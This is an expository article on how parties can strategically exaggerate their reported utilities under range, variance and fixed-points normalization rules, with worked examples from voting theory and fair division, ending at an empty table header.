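# Strategic exaggeration of stakes when shares depend on normalized reports of value

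## What is a normalized allocation, and what can a party misreport?

A normalized allocation divides resources among parties who disagree about what matters, or chooses one option for them, based on the values they report. Each party gives every possible outcome a number for how good it finds that outcome. A rule rescales each party's numbers to a common measure, adds the parties' numbers for each outcome, and selects the outcome with the largest total. Two heirs use a simple version when they each spread 100 points over the contents of a house and give every object to whoever put more points on it. Such rules belong partly to social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, and partly to mechanism design, which studies how people will act under a rule once they understand it.

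A party can be a person, a group or a value system with a claim on the outcome. Its report is the set of utility numbers it submits, true or not. Often a human or AI representative submits the report and bargains on the party's behalf. Normalization rescales the reports so that some chosen statistic, such as the gap between the utilities of the best and worst options, is equal for all parties. A party then gains nothing by multiplying all its numbers by ten, but it may still gain by changing their relative sizes or the list of outcomes they refer to.

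### Why utilities need rescaling

Utility here means a numerical summary of preferences, and the standard way to construct it comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a party likes outcome x best, z least, and y somewhere in between, and we assign x a utility of 1 and z a utility of 0. The utility of y is then the probability α at which the party is indifferent between getting y for certain and a lottery that yields x with probability α and z otherwise. If the party is indifferent at α = 0.7, y has utility 0.7.

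Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, set out the general result. Suppose a party's preferences over lotteries form a complete and consistent ordering, are continuous in the probabilities, and are never reversed by mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery. Then some function u on outcomes ranks every lottery p by its expected utility, the sum of p(x)·u(x) over all outcomes x. That function is unique only up to an increasing affine transformation, meaning that if u represents the preferences, so does a + b·u for any a and any positive b. The numbers 1, 0.7 and 0 describe the party above, and so do 1000, 700 and 0, or 30, 24 and 10. In all three versions, the step from z to y is 7/3 times the step from y to x. The preferences determine this ratio, but not where zero lies or how large one unit is.

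This freedom is harmless within one party but becomes a problem when the numbers of different parties are added. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Alice, who prefers coffee to tea, and Bob, who prefers beer to vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference in utility between her two drinks is twice as large as the difference between his. If a rule adds the raw numbers anyway, the outcome depends on the arbitrary units. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, points out the extreme case, in which a party that reports the highest utility for every item gets every item.

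Rescaling does not reveal a common unit for comparing value between people. Karni and Weymark, who defend one form of rescaling, state that treating the resulting numbers as comparable between people is a normative judgment, and that it amounts to treating everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not.

### Three rules

The range rule sets each party's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. If u(x) is a party's reported utility for option x, its normalized utility is

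(u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u),

where the minimum and maximum run over the option set, meaning all the outcomes on which the parties report. The rule then picks the option with the largest sum over parties. Economists know it as relative utilitarianism, and Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it as the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice.

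Under the variance rule the normalized utility is

(u(x) − m) / s,

where m is the mean of the party's utilities over the option set and s is their standard deviation. Every party's numbers then have mean 0 and variance 1. Statisticians use the same transformation, the z-score, to compare quantities measured in different units. Again the option with the largest sum wins. (A party that is indifferent between all options has a range and a variance of zero, so neither formula applies to it. This costs nothing, since its numbers could not affect the choice anyway.)

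The points rule works on resources directly. If v(r) is the value a party attaches to resource r, and holding nothing is worth 0, its points for r are

100 · v(r) / (sum of v over all resources),

and each resource goes to whoever gave it the most points. Computer scientists who study fair division usually make the total 1 instead of 100 and speak of unit-sum utilities. Aziz cites Adjusted Winner, a division procedure by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor, as a rule that relies on utilities normalized in this way.

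Other statistics are possible. The online post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes a version that equalizes the gap between a party's best option and its average one, which is the amount of utility an agent that knew nothing about its own preferences would give up to learn them. Another post, *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, raises the possibility of a fixed-point rule, in which the outcome of the aggregation becomes the new reference point for normalizing and the procedure repeats until nothing changes.

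The range and variance rules choose among options, while the points rule allocates resources, but the two tasks are similar because an option can be a complete division of the resources. If each party's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the parts, maximizing total normalized value over all divisions is equivalent to giving each resource to the party with the highest normalized value for it. Splitting a resource can't increase the maximum, because the total changes linearly as a share moves from one party to the other.

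### Two parties and two regions

Take two regions, R1 and R2, and two parties. Party A values R1 at 80 and R2 at 20. Party B values R1 at 60 and R2 at 40. Both report honestly. Under the points rule A has the higher number for R1 (80 against 60) and B has the higher number for R2 (40 against 20), so each takes one region. The range and variance rules, applied to the four ways of handing out whole regions, select the same division:

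| Division | Value to A | Value to B | Sum, range rule | Sum, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes both | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| A takes R1, B takes R2 | 80 | 40 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| A takes R2, B takes R1 | 20 | 60 | 0.80 | −0.45 |
| B takes both | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

When both parties report honestly, the outcome is worth 80 to A and 40 to B. Both prefer R1, and A gets it because A's preference is more lopsided than B's.

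Suppose B multiplies its report by ten, to 600 and 400. If the rule adds raw numbers, B's numbers are higher than A's for both regions, so B gets both and A gets nothing. Under the points rule, B's total is 1000, so its points are still 60 and 40 and the outcome does not change. The range and variance rules are also unaffected, because the factor of ten cancels from the numerator and denominator.

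Aziz lists this among seven reasons for normalizing, though he claims only that normalization gets around "certain trivial manipulation actions". Some of his other reasons are matters of principle. The outcome should not depend on the choice of units, one may care about the fraction of its greatest possible happiness that each party attains, and a voter who spreads a total of 1 over the alternatives has, in effect, one vote. One can also read a normalized utility as the probability that the party will like the item. The remaining two reasons are technical. Without a bound on utilities, there is little hope of proving that a procedure achieves a decent share of the maximum total. And if a procedure achieves, say, half of the maximum normalized total, then no feasible alternative would give every party at least twice as much utility and some party more than twice as much, whatever units are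 used. This last reason is the most interesting because the guarantee doesn't require comparing utility between parties.

### What is left to misreport

A party can misstate the scale of its utilities, their pattern over a fixed set of options, or the option set itself.

A misreport of scale replaces u by a + b·u, with b positive. The range and variance formulas return the same numbers for both, so the misreport has no effect. The points rule cancels the factor b but not the constant a. If A could add 100 to both its values, reporting 180 and 120, its points would be 60 and 40 instead of 80 and 20. The points rule therefore has to set the value of receiving nothing to zero for everyone before it starts.

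Pattern means the relative sizes of the numbers in a report. A report on n options contains n numbers. Range and variance normalization each fix the zero and the unit, which leaves n − 2 numbers free. With two options, a party can choose only their order. Each party's preferred option gets the higher of two fixed numbers, so the rule becomes a majority vote and there is nothing to exaggerate. With three options, a party must also place the third relative to the other two, and only its own preferences over lotteries determine the true position. Dividing points between two regions also leaves one free number, the share that goes to R1. B could win R1 by putting more than 80 of its points there.

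The option set matters because every normalizing statistic is computed from a list of options. Dhillon and Mertens start from the observation that comparing how strongly people prefer one thing to another requires further alternatives as a yardstick, so the collective ranking of two options can depend on a third. The variance rule is sensitive even to how finely one describes the same possibilities. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give a case with four options in which two utility functions, (18, 16, 6, 0) and (10, 4, 4, 22), both have a variance of 54. If the fourth option is described as two options that differ in no relevant respect, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. The rule must then compress the second function more than the first, so the second loses influence although nobody's values have changed. Their remedy is to give each option a weight, so that splitting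 an option also splits its weight. This works well for a single decision-maker with a settled view of the weights, but rival parties would have to decide who chooses them and could fight over the choice.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish narrow normalization, which uses only the options in the decision at hand, from broad normalization, which uses the expected range or variance over all the decisions that might arise. They prefer the broad kind. They prove that narrow methods can recommend X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X when options are compared two at a time. Narrow methods also erase stakes, meaning how much a party gains or loses depending on the outcome. A party that hardly cares about today's decision gets the same range or variance as one with a great deal to gain or lose. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that broad normalization is much harder to apply, since it requires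 knowing roughly where an option falls among all possible options. With several parties, it also requires a claim about decisions that nobody has yet faced, which is difficult to check.

### What it means for a rule to reward honesty

Three concepts from mechanism design describe how well a rule resists such misreports. A rule is strategy-proof if honest reporting is at least as good for each party as any other report, whatever the others report. A party under such a rule can therefore report honestly without guessing what the others will report.

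A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty gives each party the best result on average, given its beliefs about what the others value and assuming that they report honestly. A party may still regret its honesty once it has seen the other reports. Every strategy-proof rule is Bayesian incentive compatible, but the converse is false.

A set of reports is a Nash equilibrium if no party could gain by changing its own report alone. Reports can be an equilibrium even when every party exaggerates. In the two-region example, the honest reports are not an equilibrium under the points rule, because B could report 81 and 19 and get a region it values at 60 instead of one it values at 40. This one case shows that the rule is not strategy-proof, but it does not settle whether the rule is Bayesian incentive compatible, because B chose 81 knowing that A had put 80 on R1.

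### Theories file no reports

A reader can learn a lot about range and variance rules without meeting this problem, because much of their defence comes from the study of moral uncertainty. There, a single decision-maker is unsure which moral theory is true and has some degree of confidence, or credence, in each. The theories take the place of the parties, and their scales are arbitrary for the same reason that utility scales are. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a range rule for this setting, while MacAskill and colleagues defend the variance rule.

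Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base their case for variance normalization on a principle of "equal say": theories in which the decision-maker has equal credence should have equal influence over what she does. A careless choice of units violates this principle badly. For example, average utilitarianism ranks populations by average well-being, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. If their units are set equal for worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines almost every real decision about population; if they are set equal for worlds with an astronomically large population, average utilitarianism does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure a theory's influence by the distance between its normalized utilities and a flat function, which assigns every option the same utility. With ordinary Euclidean distance, this is the standard deviation up to a constant factor, so equal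 influence means equal variance. If distance is instead the largest single deviation, the same reasoning leads to the range rule. A further argument is that a tiny increase in credence in a theory should improve the expected decision, as measured by that theory, by the same amount for every theory. Only variance normalization meets this requirement.

They also think particular cases count against the range rule. If an absolutist theory treats every act as either permitted or forbidden, all its utilities are at the two ends of the scale. Under the range rule, a 1% credence in that theory can forbid a lie that would save one's family from a murderer, even if the other 99% is in a form of utilitarianism that requires the lie. The extreme utilities in this example are honest, but a party can also report utilities with that shape on purpose.

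Misreporting does not arise when the parties are moral theories, as MacAskill and colleagues note in discussing Condorcet extensions. These voting methods choose any option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, and they have a reputation for resisting tactical voting. MacAskill and colleagues write that this advantage "should bear no weight" under moral uncertainty, because the decision-maker already knows what each theory implies, so a theory's stated preferences cannot differ from its true ones. This is correct for the problem they address. MacAskill (2014) had made the same point in nearly the same words in *Normative Uncertainty*.

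But the rules are no longer confined to that problem. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention reaching "an equitable agreement between different individuals" as one use for normalization, and the abstract of their article claims equal say for "all individuals or theories". Moving from theories to people strengthens the argument from fairness. One objection to equal say is that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly, so a theory with little at stake should count for little. That objection has much less force against real parties. But with real parties, the numbers are no longer guaranteed to be true, because a party or its representative chooses what to report. Equal variance across the reports gives equal say to the reports, whatever the parties really want. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* lists, among the desirable properties of a normalization, that any agent should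 want to submit its true utility function, and leaves open whether its own proposal has this property.

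## Why do fixed scales and fixed point totals still reward exaggeration?

Under the range rule, each party still decides where to place the options between its best and its worst, and the true position is rarely the most useful one. The points rule constrains a party more, because a point assigned to one resource is no longer available for another, but a party that knows something about its rivals can often do better by misreporting.

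### The best report under the range rule

One party's report changes the outcome only when the other reports leave two options nearly level. Let p(i,j) be the pivot probability for options i and j, meaning the chance that a small change in the party's report decides between them. Suppose that close races between three or more options are too rare to matter, and that the chance of tipping the choice from j to i grows in proportion to the gap between the scores the party gives them, s(i) − s(j). Compared with giving every option the same score, the party's expected gain is then the sum, over all pairs of options, of

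p(i,j) · (s(i) − s(j)) · (u(i) − u(j)),

where u stands for the party's true utilities. This is linear in each score. Raising s(i) by one unit changes the expected gain by

the sum over all other options j of p(i,j) · (u(i) − u(j)),

and no score appears in that expression. If it is positive, the party should raise s(i) as far as the scale allows; if it is negative, the party should lower s(i) as far as it will go. An intermediate score is never better than both ends. The expression can't be negative for the party's favourite option or positive for its least favourite, so the best report uses both ends of the scale anyway, and range normalization does nothing to it.

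In *Strategic decisions under one-stage multi-candidate voting systems*, Merrill (1981) describes finding the best ballot under many voting rules as a linear program, whose solutions lie at the extreme points of the set of allowed ballots. Under the range rule, that set is a cube, and its extreme points are the corners, where every score is 0 or 1.

A party that knows nothing about the others has no reason to think one close race more likely than another. With n options and equal pivot probabilities p, the effect of giving option i one more unit becomes p · n · (u(i) − mean of u). The party therefore does best by giving the maximum to every option above its mean utility and the minimum to every option below it. In *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers*, Janson and Smith (2024) derive this threshold for approval voting, in which voters mark as many candidates as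 they like and the candidate with the most marks wins. They assume only that the voter's beliefs about the other votes are symmetric across candidates, and nothing else about how those votes are distributed.

Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System* quotes a numerical example from Samuel Merrill's 1988 book on multicandidate elections. A voter has utilities of 100, 70, 50 and 0 for four candidates, with a mean of 55, and rates them on a scale from 0 to 100. The third column below shows n · (u − mean), the effect of giving a candidate one more point, leaving out the common factor p.

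| Candidate | Utility and honest score | Effect of one more point | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | +180 | 100 |
| B | 70 | +60 | 100 |
| C | 50 | −20 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −220 | 0 |

Raising B from 70 to 100 adds 30 · 60 = 1,800, and dropping C from 50 to 0 adds 50 · 20 = 1,000. The honest ballot's total is 21,200 and the exaggerated ballot's is 24,000. Averaged over the six pairs of candidates, these are Merrill's figures of 3,533 and 4,000, so exaggeration makes the ballot about 13% more effective. The figures are only useful for comparing ballots under the same rule. (When Merrill gives the same voter the variance rule, the honest ballot comes out ahead.)

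The same threshold works for dividing resources if parties can report freely on whole divisions. In the two-region example, the four divisions are worth 0, 40, 60 and 100 to party B, with a mean of 50, so B should report 0 for the first two and 1 for the others. If A reports honestly, the normalized sums are 1.00 when A takes both regions, 0.80 when A takes R1 and B takes R2, 1.20 when A takes R2 and B takes R1, and 1.00 when B takes both. B gets R1 instead of R2 without needing any information about A.

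The threshold changes when the voter has more information. Janson and Smith give a more general rule of thumb, which is to approve every candidate whose utility exceeds the winner's expected utility, and a case where it fails. A voter has utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C. Exactly half of the other voters approve A but not B, the other half approve B but not A, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to approve C. In a large electorate, C wins half the time and A and B each win a quarter of the time, so the expected utility is 4. Under the rule of thumb, the voter approves A and B, which leaves those two tied and the expected utility at 4. Approving only A raises it to 5. The pivot formula gives the right answer because the only close race that is at all likely is between A and B. The best report is still all-or-nothing, but to choose it, the voter has to know which races are close.

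Sometimes the best report even reverses the true order of two options. In *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, Smith (2005) supposes that two liberals and two conservatives are running. A voter expects the two liberals to tie with each other and the two conservatives to do the same, but doesn't know which pair will be ahead. The voter should then give the maximum score to the better liberal and the better conservative and the minimum to the other two, even if the voter prefers both liberals to both conservatives. Smith shows that this kind of reversal requires at least four candidates, and that a voter never needs to score a favourite below the maximum.

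### When an all-or-nothing report is not the best one

The linear formula depends on its assumptions about close races. Smith proves that under those assumptions an all-or-nothing report is optimal or negligibly worse. He proves the same for elections where each candidate is vastly more likely to win than the next. The voter can then choose scores in order, starting with the likeliest winner, because a less likely candidate's score affects the earlier choices only if that candidate wins. The voter gives each candidate the maximum if it is better than what they expect from the more likely ones, and the minimum if it is worse. In Smith's model of a large electorate, where a poll gives the mean and spread of the total vote, the candidates' chances of winning become this unequal as the number of voters grows.

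The problem is even easier for a voter who knows every other ballot. That voter can give the maximum score to their favorite among the candidates who can still win, and to anyone they like better, and the minimum to the rest.

Smith concedes that his assumptions about likelihoods and close races usually fail in small elections. In his simplest counterexample, the last voter has utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for A, B and C, and does not know whether the other voters' total scores are (1, 1.1, 1) or (0, 1.1, 1.2). The ballot (1, 0, 0) elects A in the first case but C in the second. The ballot (1, 1, 0) elects B in both. The honest ballot (1, 0.5, 0) elects A in the first case and B in the second, which is the best result the voter can get in each.

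The example supports honesty less than it seems to. B overtakes C in the second case once its score exceeds 0.1, and overtakes A in the first case only if its score exceeds 0.9, so any score between 0.1 and 0.9 works equally well. A voter with a utility of 9.5 for B would have to understate it.

In Smith's other two examples, a voter gives A the maximum and C the minimum and must choose a score for B. The voter knows one other ballot completely and treats the rest as random, one in the first example and two in the second. Smith estimated the expected utility of several scores for B from 25 million simulated elections.

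| Score for B | Three voters (true utility of B 0.832) | Four voters (true utility of B 0.940) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, 1 | 0.8354 | 0.9435 |
| Honest, 0.83 or 0.94 | 0.8436 | 0.9441 |
| Best found, 0.58 or 0.46 | 0.8512 | 0.9478 |
| Minimum, 0 | 0.8359 | 0.9409 |

An honest report does better than either extreme report, but the best report understates B by a wide margin. All the differences are less than 2% of the honest ballot's utility. Nuñez and Laslier (2010), in *Overstating*, also find that strategic voters exaggerate in the equilibria of large elections but need not when there are few voters. A division among three or four value systems is closer to the small case, so its parties may have little reason to make extreme reports, but they still have a reason to misreport their values.

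Exaggerating well takes little skill where the large-election results hold. In Smith's simulations with four and five candidates, a fully optimal ballot typically improved on an honest threshold ballot by about one part in a thousand.

### Exaggerating with a fixed total of points

Under a fixed total, a party that raises one number must lower another, but how well this curbs exaggeration depends on what the points decide. In cumulative voting, each voter spreads a fixed total over the candidates, and the candidate with the most points wins. The voter's expected gain is again linear in the points, so every point should go where it adds the most to that gain. Smith finds that in a large electorate this means giving the whole total to whichever of the two frontrunners the voter prefers. The best report is therefore more extreme than under the range rule, where a voter can fully support several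 candidates.

Under the points rule for resources, each resource is a separate contest. In the two-region example, B rose from 40 to 60 by reporting 81 and 19, just enough to outbid A on R1. This misreport would have made sense even if B had known nothing about A. Suppose A puts a points on R1 and B puts b. B wins R1 if b is larger than a, and R2 if b is smaller. Apart from ties, B always gets exactly one region, and raising b only makes it more likely that this is R1, the region B prefers.

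The argument holds only when B has a single opponent. If two opponents report (70, 30) and (90, 10), B wins R2 by honestly reporting 40 points for it, but wins nothing by reporting (81, 19).

With three regions, exaggeration can fail even against one opponent. Suppose B values them at 50, 30 and 20 but reports 61, 26 and 13.

| A's report | B gets if honest | B gets after reporting 61, 26, 13 |
|---|---|---|
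| 60, 25, 15 | R2 and R3, worth 50 | R1 and R2, worth 80 |
| 65, 27, 8 | R2 and R3, worth 50 | R3, worth 20 |

Against the first opponent, the 11 extra points are just enough to win R1, which makes up for losing R3. Against the second, those points are wasted, and B loses R2, which it would have won if it had kept the 4 points there.

If B knew A's report exactly, it could do well in both cases by slightly outbidding A on every region except the one B wants least, using the points that A put on that region. Against (65, 27, 8), for example, a report of (67, 29, 4) wins R1 and R2 for a value of 80. This fails only if A puts nothing on B's least wanted region.

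When a party is uncertain about its rivals' bids, one more point on a region is worth the party's value for that region multiplied by the chance that the point wins it. If the rivals' highest bids are spread evenly over some interval, this chance is constant within it, and the next point should go to the most valuable region. Honesty is optimal only if the chance is inversely proportional to the points already placed on a region. A region worth twice as much would then hold twice as many points, and the next point would be half as likely to win it. Some beliefs about rivals meet this condition, but the rule does not produce them.

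### How much does a manipulator need to know?

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, propose a way to measure how well uncertainty about other parties' reports protects a rule against misreporting. They call a misreport profitable if it leaves the party better off than honesty for some combination of the other reports, and safe if it never leaves the party worse off than honesty, whatever the others report. A party that refuses all risk will only use misreports that are both. Learning some of the other reports rules out some combinations, which can turn a risky misreport into a safe one. The RAT-degree of a rule (RAT stands for risk-avoiding truthful) is the smallest number of other parties whose reports, if known, could give some party a safe and profitable misreport. The degree is 0 if a party can safely exploit the rule without knowing any other reports.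 A strategy-proof rule never allows a profitable misreport, so its degree is set to n, the number of parties.

Without normalization, a rule that gives each good to whoever reports the highest value for it scores 0. Hartman and colleagues assume that reports have an upper limit. A party that reports the limit for every good never wins fewer goods than it would by reporting truthfully, and extra goods never make it worse off.

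Normalizing the reports to a fixed total raises the score to 1 if there are at least three goods. The proof that it is at least 1 starts from the fact that any misreport must raise the number for one good and lower it for another. Suppose every other party puts nothing on the good with the raised number, a little more than the misreport on the good with the lowered one, and more than the misreport on everything else. The misreporting party then gains nothing and loses the good whose number it lowered. For B's report of 61, 26 and 13, their construction gives rivals who report 0, 28 and 72. An honest B wins R1 and R2, worth 80, whereas the misreport wins only R1, worth 50. (This is also why the theorem requires three goods. With two goods and one opponent, overstating the preferred good is safe apart from ties.)

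Knowing one rival's report is enough to remove this protection. Suppose B knows that A will report 0, 55 and 45 but doesn't know what a third party will report. An honest B can't win R2 or R3, because its 30 and 20 points are below A's. It loses nothing by moving all 100 points to R1, and it gains R1 whenever the third party has put between 50 and 100 points there. The misreport is now safe and profitable, so the degree is exactly 1. If there are only two parties, knowing one rival's report means knowing everything, as in B's gain against (60, 25, 15).

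A score of 1 is low for a rule with many parties. A first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, scores 0. If the winner instead pays a weighted average of the highest and second-highest bids, the score is n − 1. Taking turns to pick goods scores 1 when there are more goods than parties but at most twice as many. Hartman and colleagues also construct a rule for dividing goods that scores n − 1 and guarantees that no party envies another's bundle once one suitable good is removed from it. This rule uses the binary digits of the largest reported value to decide which party to favour, and it works only if reports are neither normalized nor capped. It is hard to manipulate because any unknown report might change who is favoured, and few parties would want that in a real division.

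A low score means that ignorance of one's rivals is weak protection against exaggeration, because a single leak could be enough. Value systems' published platforms and negotiating histories have often revealed much more. But the score is based on the worst case, a single combination of reports, so it does not measure how often a party will be in that position or how much it will gain. In the example above, for instance, A had to put nothing at all on the region that B wants most.

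The RAT-degree also does not account for parties that are willing to take risks. Hartman and colleagues note that randomness can eliminate safe manipulations in voting. With some small probability, the rule picks one voter at random and elects that voter's favourite; otherwise it counts votes as usual. Any voter who misstates a favourite then risks a worse result. If the probability is tiny, however, a voter who cares about the average result will exaggerate almost as readily as before. A representative trying to maximize its party's expected value is this kind of voter, so the calculations with pivot probabilities describe its incentives better than the RAT-degree does.

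### Is it harmless if the range rule becomes approval voting?

One reply is that extreme reports do little damage. If every party gives each option either 0 or 1, range voting becomes approval voting, which is a respectable way to choose. Dhillon and Mertens expected this to happen except perhaps when there are very few voters. *Preference Intensity Representation*, a later article by Nuñez and Laslier, shows that in large elections, two rules that add up scores have equivalent equilibria if they have the same extremal ballots, up to a change of scale. A ballot is extremal if it distinguishes between the options and is not a mixture of other allowed ballots. Range and approval voting have the same extremal ballots, the all-or-nothing ones, so offering strategic voters a finer scale makes no difference to the equilibria. The article adds that the result fails for small electorates.

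The reply also assumes that all parties exaggerate. If only some do, they gain at the expense of those who report honestly. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes 99 voters using a scale from 0 to 100, of whom 98 rate A one point above B. The last voter gives A 0 and B 100, and B wins by two points. Range normalization would prevent this if A and B were the only options, since it would stretch each of the 98 small differences to the full scale. The problem returns if there is a third option that everyone dislikes. For example, 98 parties might have normalized utilities of 1, 0.99 and 0 for A, B and C, while the last has 0.99, 1 and 0. If all are honest, A wins by 98.99 to 98.02. If the last party reports 0 for A, B wins by 98.02 to 98.

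The advantage gained by exaggerating may not last. *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) considers elections in which officials also publish how many voters preferred each of two candidates. It predicts that if most voters preferred the loser to the winner, the loser's supporters would suspect the other side of exaggerating and would exaggerate in the next election. Eventually everyone would exaggerate, and the election would become a majority vote. No data support this prediction, but voters do have an incentive to act this way.

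Even when everyone exaggerates, the reports lose some information about strength of preference, which defeats part of the purpose of adopting the range rule to add those strengths up. If a party has utilities of 100, u and 0 for three options and considers all close races equally likely, it approves the middle option when u is above 50. It therefore reports 51 the same way as 99 but the opposite way from 49. This can change the result. Suppose three parties have utilities of 100, 49 and 0 for A, B and C, and two parties have 0, 100 and 0. If everyone reports honestly, B wins by 347 to 300. If everyone uses the threshold, A wins by three approvals to two, because the three parties' considerable liking for B no longer counts.

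Some information about intensity can survive, because a party's threshold depends on its utilities. Durand, Macé and Núñez study strategic approval voting among three candidates, with a random number of voters, in *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games*. In every stable equilibrium, voters regard one of the candidates as out of contention. In some of these equilibria, a voter's best ballot depends only on how the voter ranks the candidates, while in others it also depends on the intensity of the voter's preferences. Which kind occurs depends on the voters' shared expectations, so an observer can't simply infer strength of preference from the approval totals.

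Approval voting doesn't eliminate strategy either. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* uses computer simulations of eight voting rules to estimate how often sincere voting is an equilibrium, meaning that no group of voters could gain by changing its ballots together. Approval and range voting are among the four rules most vulnerable to strategic voting. Under either one, a party still has to guess which options could win before deciding which to approve or score highly, and a party with better information about the others will make a better choice.

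## Does equalizing variance make honesty the best report?

Under the variance rule, unlike the range rule, pushing the middle options to the ends of the scale usually shrinks the gap between the top and bottom options, because it raises the standard deviation by which the rule divides every number. The voter from Samuel Merrill's 1988 book, for example, has utilities of 100, 70, 50 and 0 for A, B, C and D. The honest ballot has a standard deviation of 36.4, so it puts A 2.75 standard deviations above D. The ballot 100, 100, 0, 0, which was best under the range rule, has a standard deviation of 50 and puts A only 2 standard deviations above D. It puts B further above C than the honest ballot does, but it scores A the same as B, and C the same as D.

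A voter who considers all close races equally likely can expect to gain less from exaggerating than from voting honestly. In the passage that Accurate Democracy quotes, Merrill puts the expected gain at 97.1 for the honest ballot and 80.0 for the exaggerated one. These figures are averages over the six pairs of candidates, in units of one point of the voter's utility times one standard deviation of the ballot.

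### Why honesty wins when all races are equally close

Let u(i) be the party's true utility for option i, m the mean of these utilities and s their standard deviation. Let v(i) be the scores that the rule computes from the party's report, which always have mean 0 and variance 1. The pivot formula for the range rule still applies, because it depends only on the scores that the rule adds up. If every pair of n options has the same pivot probability p, the expected gain is

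the sum over all pairs of p · (v(i) − v(j)) · (u(i) − u(j)) = p · n · (the sum over all options of v(i) · (u(i) − m)).

The sum on the right is the inner product of the report and the true utilities measured from their mean. Fixing the variance fixes the length of the report, since the squares of its n scores must add up to n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors of given lengths is largest when they point in the same direction. The best scores are therefore (u(i) − m) / s, which are the scores the rule computes from an honest report.

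For any other report, the gain equals the honest gain times the correlation between the report and the true utilities. In Merrill's example, the exaggerated ballot has a correlation of 0.824 with the voter's utilities, and multiplying this by the honest gain of 97.1 gives his figure of 80.0. Small lies reduce the gain only slightly. For example, a voter who rates B at 80 instead of 70 loses 0.6% of the gain.

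The expected gain from an honest report is p · n² · s, so each party expects the same benefit, measured in units of its own standard deviation. The second argument for "equal say" in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* is similar, and also starts from complete uncertainty about the other utility functions. This uncertainty both makes the variance rule fair and makes honesty the best report.

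Under the range rule, the allowed ballots form a cube, and voters have an incentive to choose its corners. Merrill therefore looked for a set of ballots in which every point is an extreme point, and chose a sphere, which has this property. In the resulting procedure, which he called standard-score voting, voters rate candidates from 0 to 100, and each voter's ratings are converted to z-scores before they are added. He had already studied a z-score rule in *Strategic decisions under one-stage multi-candidate voting systems*, where he classed it as "minimal", meaning that any allowed ballot except abstention could be the uniquely best one for some voter. Minimality alone does not make voters honest, since approval voting is minimal too.

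According to Merrill, Coleman (1982) reached an equivalent rule by asking how to convert cast votes into counted votes so that voters would do best by casting a linear transformation of their utilities. His answer simplifies to dividing each rating by the standard deviation and a constant. It does not subtract the mean, which makes no difference because adding the same number to all of one voter's scores cannot change the winner.

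The idea returned three decades later in Owen Cotton-Barratt's work on combining moral theories, *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013). Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these normalizations with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that Cotton-Barratt showed that variance normalization resists strategic distortion "in a certain sense", provided that a utility function does not "know" what the others will be. Armstrong admits that he never fully understood the point.

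### Other statistics do not have this property

Variance is only one measure of spread. It follows from using Euclidean distance between utility functions, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that this is not obviously the right distance. They also consider the average distance of an option from the median option and the average distance between two options. Earlier writers suggested equalizing the gap between the best option and the average one, or between the average and the worst. The table applies the formula above to Merrill's voter under each of these rules, again with all close races equally likely. These calculations are not from the article.

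| Statistic that the rule equalizes | Best report for A, B, C, D | Advantage over honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100, 70, 50, 0 (honest) | none |
| Average distance between two options | 100, 100, 100, 0 | 11% |
| Range | 100, 100, 0, 0 | 13% |
| Average distance from the median | 100, 100, 100, 0 | 25% |
| Best minus average | 100, 100, 100, 0 | 87% |
| Average minus worst | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 87% |

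Under every rule but the first, the allowed reports form a shape with flat faces and corners, so the best report is at a corner. The last two rules are the worst because a party can shrink the gap that the rule divides by. If the voter reports 100, 100, 100, 0, the average is 75, only 25 points below the top, and A ends up 4 units above D. An honest report puts A 2.2 units above D. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject these two rules on grounds of fairness, because the rules treat a utility function and its mirror image differently. When parties can lie, the incentive to exaggerate is another reason to reject both. It also counts against the rules based on the median and on the average distance between options, although those rules did well in the article's test cases.

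### When some races are closer than others

Parties usually have some idea of which options could win. Let t(i,j) be the pivot probability for options i and j, now allowed to differ from pair to pair. The gain becomes

the sum over all pairs of t(i,j) · (v(i) − v(j)) · (u(i) − u(j)),

which equals the sum over all options of v(i) · g(i), where

g(i) = the sum over all other options j of t(i,j) · (u(i) − u(j)).

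Under the range rule, a party uses only the signs of these g(i) to decide whether to push each option's score up or down. By the same argument as before, its best report under the variance rule is proportional to the g(i) themselves.

This report is honest for every possible pattern of utilities only if all the pivot probabilities are equal. If a party values option i at 1 and every other option at 0, an honest report gives the other options equal scores. But g(j) is −t(i,j) for each other option j, so honesty is best only if i is equally likely to tie with each of them. The same argument applies to every i, so all the pivot probabilities must be equal.

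Merrill mentions unequal probabilities in one sentence, writing that the best ballot then still uses the full scale but "may not be exactly in proportion to utilities". That is true, but it doesn't show how large the departure can be. In the next table, a tie between A and B becomes more likely while all other ties remain equally likely. The ballots are calculated from the g(i) and rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

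| Chance of an A–B tie relative to any other tie | Best ballot (A, B, C, D) | Honest ballot's share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|---|
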